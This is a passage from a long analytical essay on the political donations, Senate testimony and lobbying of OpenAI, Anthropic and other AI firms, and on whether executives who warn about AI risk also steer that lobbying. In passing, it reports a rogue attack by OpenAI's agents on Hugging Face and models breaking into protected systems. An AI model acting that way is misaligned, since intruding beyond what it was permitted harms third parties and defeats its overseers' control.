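The network also used tactics that OpenAI publicly rejected. Days after the June 1 statement, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several fake accounts on X. A month earlier, WIRED had reported that the group was paying influencers on TikTok and Instagram to spread its message without saying who was paying. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, listed OpenAI first among the network's funders.

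### What Anthropic and its staff gave

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has donated openly as a company. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, for a total of $40 million. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's first donation made up at most a quarter of that.

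Neither donation may pay for campaigning for or against a candidate. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed this restriction only in April, when a reporter asked whether the first donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. News outlets had assumed that the money would fund Public First Action's super PACs, and neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit had corrected them. The mistake probably helped Public First Action by making it look able to match Leading the Future. The Brockmans' second $25 million had a similar effect for Leading the Future, since politicians may respond to money they expect a group to spend.

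The restriction also has a limited effect, because a restricted gift can still raise the amount a nonprofit may spend on elections. A nonprofit of this kind may spend money on elections as long as this is not its primary activity, which lawyers usually interpret as less than half of its spending. A nonprofit with $30 million in unrestricted money could therefore spend almost $15 million on elections. If a company then gave it $20 million solely for public education, its budget would rise to $50 million and its election limit to almost $25 million. It could spend $10 million more of its unrestricted money on elections, though none of the company's gift. Public First Action may have a lower limit in practice, and its super PACs can also raise money directly.

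Anthropic's staff have put personal money into elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, the main super PAC linked to the nonprofit, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). Mission Local reported that five employees, including the safety researcher Jan Leike, gave it another $2.2 million. Other outlets counted four employees and $1.26 million, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage. Mission Local's count is probably better because it runs through June 2026 and names all five donors.

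| Donor | Recipient | Paid | Can it pay for election campaigning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million of $50 million pledged | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Leading the Future | $50 million | Yes |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | No |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Yes |
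| Five Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million | Yes |
| One Google DeepMind engineer | Public First | $250,000 | Yes |

Sam Altman has given much less than Brockman or Amodei. Mission Local found that he gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced a bill to regulate AI.

### When a donation is really personal

Brockman's donation was personal in the legal sense, because he and his wife gave their own money under their own names. It is harder to judge whether the donation was independent of OpenAI. The same doubt applies to Amodei's donation and, to a lesser extent, to the employees' donations.

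Unlike a gift to a hospital, Brockman's donation to Leading the Future could benefit his company. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and defeating such rules could help OpenAI release products sooner. Brockman may sincerely think this is good for everyone, and he wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI did not mean being against regulation, but he had a business reason to give as well as a political one. If the employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance owned OpenAI shares, they had a financial reason not to give, because the laws they wanted could make those shares less valuable. That makes it easier to believe that they acted as private citizens.

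A donor's job title alone is a poor test of whether a donation is personal. The super PAC's filing lists Brockman as OpenAI's "president and co-founder", but the form has a space for every individual donor's employer and occupation. Guardrails Alliance also benefited from its donors' employer, since few reporters would have written about a $5,000 donation from an engineer at a bank. But Brockman negotiates for OpenAI, which nobody expects Gabriel Wu to do. In the fall of 2026, Brockman signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on the company's behalf, according to Rozen. A member of Congress who meets him to discuss such an agreement is also meeting someone who has helped pay for campaigns against legislators.

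Lehane's help is the best reason to doubt that Brockman's donation was separate from OpenAI. Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, advised on creating the super PAC and gave Brockman general advice on political giving. His contacts made his advice valuable, so if he gave it during working hours, OpenAI contributed something of value even though it paid nothing. He may have given it in his spare time, as someone who had already helped build a super PAC for the crypto industry. OpenAI acknowledges that people consulted him at the start and says he is not involved now, but it has not said whether he was acting for the company at the time. There is no sign that anyone in Global Affairs helped the employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance.

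OpenAI disowned Leading the Future on June 1, about nine months after the Brockmans' money arrived and most of the way through the campaign against Bores. By then the company could not recover the money or stop the advertisements. Disowning an employee's donation is much easier, because few people would mistake it for company policy. When WIRED asked about the gifts to Guardrails Alliance, OpenAI only had to refer to its June statement.

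Amodei's donation is arguably less separate from his company than Brockman's. Anthropic funds the nonprofit, Amodei funds the super PAC linked to it, and both want the same laws. His money can help elect candidates, which Anthropic's cannot. But Anthropic has not tried to distance itself from the group's aims, so voters can easily tell what the company wants. With OpenAI, voters had to decide whether the company's endorsements or its president's donations better reflected what it wanted.

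Another Anthropic co-founder, Tom Brown, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. His earlier donations had not gone to Republicans, and the change coincided with Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the Trump administration, according to Shultz's *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026). Brown's political views may have changed, but the donation would be useful to Anthropic either way.

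The ban on contributions by federal contractors gives companies another reason to leave election spending to their executives. The president of a contractor that wants friendlier legislators can make donations that the company cannot. The label "personal capacity" is therefore weaker evidence of independence at a company that sells to the government than at one that is free to donate.

Bruce Freed, whose Center for Political Accountability wants companies to disclose more of their political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the reputational risk when executives' donations overlap with the company's business or regulatory interests. A board could forbid its top executives to fund groups that campaign on the company's own regulation, though this would restrict their political freedom considerably. It could instead bar the company's lobbyists from helping with such donations.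 Under that rule, Brockman could still have given the $25 million, but Lehane could not have advised him on it or helped set up the super PAC.

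## Whether the executives who warn of risk also direct the lobbying

Greg Brockman helped pay for campaigns against supporters of strict AI laws, then signed a voluntary safety accord on OpenAI's behalf. If executives who warn about AI often take part in their companies' politics like this, the separation explanation loses its fourth premise, that the leaders who warn of the risks did not choose the lobbying position.

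Testimony to legislators is some of the best evidence on whether the executives who warn of risk also direct the lobbying, because executives give it in person and their staff cannot fully script their answers to questions.

### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman testified at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI (transcript in Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025). He said the agency could "take that license away" to enforce safety standards.

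Two years later, on May 8, 2025, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he acknowledged that AI would create "new risk areas" but proposed no license or new agency. Most of the statement covered AI's benefits and the chips, energy and data centers it needs. He asked for less regulation than before, even though he was confident that artificial general intelligence would arrive during President Trump's term.

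The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman replied that it "would be disastrous", according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*. He argued that America's influence depends on making the products people most want, and that restrictions on training data or infrastructure could let another country make better ones. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman did not think it was necessary, though he said it could help.

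The two quoted positions conflict less than they seem to. Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed system, and someone could reject that while still wanting licenses for a handful of the most powerful models. But Altman did not mention licensing even when Senator Brian Schatz asked him whether industry self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said it was not and that "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he "learned more about how the world works".

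Lobbyists probably briefed Altman before both hearings, but he was not just reading their text. The transcript in Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (2025) shows that he departed from his prepared remarks to tell a story about growing up with a computer in St. Louis, and remarked that he didn't want to live in Europe either. Altman himself made the best-known licensing proposal and later argued against something close to it, so a lack of communication between departments can't explain the difference.

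The difference in audience might explain Altman's change in position. He proposed licensing to a Democratic chairman who wanted rules, and later attacked prior approval in front of a Republican chairman who opposed them. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. Lima-Strong also described a shift among other industry leaders, which suggests a cause outside OpenAI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Cruz that he agreed with Altman and that the country should avoid preapproval requirements at the state level too.

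Nils Brunsson's Swedish politicians kept contradictory positions apart by time and audience in much the same way.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

OpenAI's European lobbying supports the separation explanation better, at least at the start. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements, such as transparency and human oversight, on AI systems it classifies as "high risk". In June 2022, three OpenAI staff members met Commission officials in Brussels and said they were worried that the act would classify general-purpose systems as high risk by default.

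A Commission source told Perrigo that the staff did not explain what good regulation would look like. OpenAI did so in a seven-page paper that it sent to European officials that September. It asked them to:

- avoid treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, as high risk by default
- drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work
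- exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to edit
- let companies update their systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment

A safety researcher might well have supported the last request. The others would mainly have reduced the burden on OpenAI and its customers.

The version of the act that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, did not include the amendment. It gave the companies behind powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to tell how much influence OpenAI had.

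Perrigo contrasted this lobbying with Altman's tour of world capitals in May and June 2023, when he repeatedly called for global AI regulation. The dates weaken the contrast, because OpenAI sent the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. Both the company and Altman could have changed their minds in between. OpenAI's spokesperson told Perrigo that policymakers had requested the paper and that the act had changed substantially since then.

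Altman's own comments are stronger evidence against the separation explanation. In May 2023, the month of his Senate testimony, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning. Whatever he knew about the paper in 2022, by the following spring he was personally criticizing the law his staff had tried to soften.

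He might still have been consistent. GPT-3 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a person could want licenses for much more powerful models without wanting strict rules for every chatbot. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, found the company's position harder to defend because OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but objected when they proposed making such measures a legal minimum. If OpenAI was already taking the precautions, a law requiring them should have added little burden, unless it also covered many harmless uses, as OpenAI thought it did.

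### Statements and lobbying in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI's executives were again asking for more safeguards. On July 1, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards and analyze risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. Later that month, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brockman suggested that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do, according to Forlini's *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

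The company's lobbying agenda was similar. Four weeks before Altman's article, OpenAI had called for the United States to lead on international standards and suggested that governments consider international bodies to coordinate on frontier risks. OpenAI wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. The center is part of NIST, whose standards Altman had thought unnecessary a year earlier. But OpenAI did not propose requiring companies to get the center's approval before releasing a model, so its agenda was still compatible with Altman's attack on prior approval.

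Lehane used Brockman's arguments in his September 9 call for mandatory national rules. Brockman had described a "defenders window", a limited period in which AI can help people secure important computer systems before attackers widely acquire similar abilities. Lehane thought policymakers had a similarly short time to establish safeguards, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He wanted the rules to cover only the few companies building the most capable models. He also wanted companies to notify any organization whose protected systems their models had broken into, as OpenAI had recently had to do.

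Twenty days later, Brockman signed a weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, Rozen reported. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, and President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

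Lehane had written in his post that AI-accelerated research required more than voluntary commitments. Signing the accord did not contradict this, because a company can make a voluntary commitment while asking for a law. But if the commitment makes Congress feel less need to act, the company avoids the law it asked for, and outsiders cannot tell whether it still wanted that law.

| Period | What OpenAI's executives said publicly | What the company lobbied for | Do they fit? |
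|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | Altman proposed licensing but criticized the EU AI Act | Lighter rules in the EU AI Act | Partly |
| 2024 | Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before | Defeat of SB 1047 | Poorly |
| 2025 | Altman attacked prior approval | A federal provision effectively barring state AI regulation | Well |
| 2026 | Altman and Brockman called attention to risks and safeguards | State safety laws and mandatory federal rules, followed by preemption | Mostly |

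Altman and the company's lobbyists both asked for less regulation in 2025 and more in 2026. This is easier to explain if Altman and other senior executives set the direction, although the lobbyists and executives could also have reacted separately to the same events, such as Trump's election and the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's lobbying position changed before Altman's public one. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, nine months before he told the Senate how much he disliked prior approval. He may already have changed his mind privately, or his lobbyists may have persuaded him, as Lee Drutman's interviews with corporate lobbyists suggest can happen. If they did, their influence would have come from working closely with the chief executive rather than separately from him.

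The 2026 row relies on what OpenAI has chosen to publish. In one clear conflict that year, Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI while the super PAC he had helped fund was supporting candidates who opposed restrictions on AI.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the fourth premise is false for most of the company's history. Dario Amodei signed the company's final letter on SB 1047, and Jack Clark wrote about his fear of AI while he was in charge of the company's lobbying. Both men were involved in policy themselves, so if either missed a conflict, it was not because someone else was handling policy.

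Anthropic's lobbying also matches its warnings more closely than OpenAI's does. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI was seeking to let companies comply with the bill through agreements made elsewhere, and it listed SB 53 among the laws it supports only after the bill had passed. A company that thinks its models might soon help someone build a weapon has good reason to want every developer to meet SB 53's requirements.

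But SB 53 also required few changes from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy voluntarily. The law made its competitors do the same. It also gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, the deadline Anthropic had requested in 2024. Anthropic's endorsement therefore shows that its leaders want some binding rules, but not that they would accept rules that slowed the company down.

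Anthropic's federal positions are better evidence because they made it enemies in the Trump administration, which buys AI and controls chip exports. Anthropic opposed the 2025 provision against state regulation, and Amodei has called federal preemption of state AI rules "too blunt", according to Rozen. The company has also spent heavily to lobby for regulation, giving $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns on the issue.

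OpenAI's and Anthropic's stated positions are closer than their rivalry suggests, because OpenAI and the group Anthropic funds would both accept preemption of state AI laws under the right federal law. They could still disagree sharply over whether a particular bill was strong enough, and in 2025 the companies disagreed about whether to block state laws without a federal law in place.

Anthropic has its own inconsistencies. It asked California to remove most of the state's power to act before a catastrophe, and it signed the same self-policing accord as OpenAI. Critics who apply a strict standard to OpenAI should count these actions too.

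The difference in lobbying can be explained without reference to departments, because Anthropic's founders seem to have wanted stricter laws than Altman did. Anthropic's founders ran policy and the company is the more consistent one, which fits the separation explanation. But Altman also both warned about AI and spoke for his company to legislators, and he was less consistent. A person who does both jobs can still be inconsistent if they want different things at different times or tell different audiences different things.

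Anthropic's March 2026 reorganization, which put Clark's researchers and the lobbyists under different leaders, provides a little more evidence. This separation was predicted to move the company's lobbying away from its warnings, but it has not visibly done so yet. In the spring Anthropic opposed Illinois's proposed liability shield, and in July it made its second $20 million donation. However, a few months is a short time for habits to change.

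Google might fit the fourth premise better than either company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Altman, but Google's lobbyists answer to Kent Walker. Google pushed for the 2025 provision against state regulation, and Hassabis may have supported that decision or had no part in it.

### How leaders could miss what their lobbyists do

Defenders of the separation explanation can accept that Altman sometimes speaks for OpenAI and still argue that he does not choose most of what it lobbies for. A chief executive has many other decisions to make, and a large AI company now follows hundreds of bills.

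Executives can lose control of lobbying by approving summaries without seeing the details. Suppose OpenAI's policy staff had told Altman in 2022 that they supported the EU's goals but wanted the EU to judge general-purpose models by how customers use them. That summary would have sounded reasonable and accurately described much of the paper, but it would have left out that the company also wanted to delete an amendment on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. There is no public record of what Altman saw. Drutman's interviews are still the best evidence that executives rely on such summaries.

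An executive who relies on summaries could more plausibly be unaware of the company's position on an obscure bill than on a famous one. Jason Kwon, a senior executive, signed OpenAI's letter on SB 1047, and reporters covered the bill for months. Altman may not have read every amendment, but he very likely knew OpenAI's position.

There is more direct evidence that OpenAI's leaders delegate to specialists. Perrigo reports that three staff members, not Altman, opened the company's talks with the Commission. Lehane led the decision to propose a ballot measure on children's use of AI. But delegation doesn't establish who directed the lobbying. In 2025 Altman told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". If he gave his lobbyists the same aim, they could have decided on their own to resist audits and waiting periods.

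Executives may also fail to notice a conflict until somebody points it out. The best example is Brockman, who told staff he felt terrible about the super PAC's effect on OpenAI only after they had complained, as Lovely reported. But he may have seen the conflict from the start and changed course only when the complaints became damaging.

After the early years, OpenAI's executives could not plausibly claim to be unaware that the company's lobbying conflicted with its calls for regulation. TIME reported the conflict over the EU AI Act in a headline in June 2023, and in August 2024 two former employees publicly accused Altman of calling for regulation and then opposing it. From then on, any senior executive who wanted to avoid such conflicts could have asked a safety researcher to read each important letter before it went out. OpenAI is not known to have made this a rule.

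### When leaders set the line and separation helps sustain it

A combination of the two explanations fits OpenAI better than either one alone. In this view, leaders choose the direction, and separate departments make the resulting conflict easier to tolerate. Altman stated the general aim himself, Kwon and Lehane turned it into positions on particular bills, and most safety researchers had no formal role in the process.

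Separation could have made this easier by directing much of the criticism at Lehane and, perhaps more usefully for the leaders, by delaying arguments with staff. At the tense meeting in May 2026, employees complained about a super PAC that had received Brockman's money eight months earlier. If researchers had known about the donation beforehand and been able to object, he might have given less, demanded more control over how the group spent it, or ignored them.

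On this view, separation affects how long a conflict lasts and how much trouble it causes the leaders, but has less effect on which side of a bill the company takes. That would explain why protests changed OpenAI's public statements in 2026 more clearly than they changed its position on SB 1047, which its leaders had committed to before most of the signers spoke up.

The mixed view is weakest on motive, because no public document shows that OpenAI's leaders kept researchers away from lobbying to avoid arguments. An ordinary division of labor could have given them the same benefit by accident. A less suspicious version of the view requires only that the leaders found the arrangement comfortable and had no strong reason to change it.

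A company's warnings and lobbying could also be inconsistent for reasons unrelated to how it is organized. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozen notes that federal requirements that delayed new models could reduce profits. An executive can also fear AI and sincerely think a particular law is badly written, as Anthropic's leaders did with the first version of SB 1047 they commented on. People also change their minds, as Altman said he had in 2025 and Lehane said OpenAI had in 2026.
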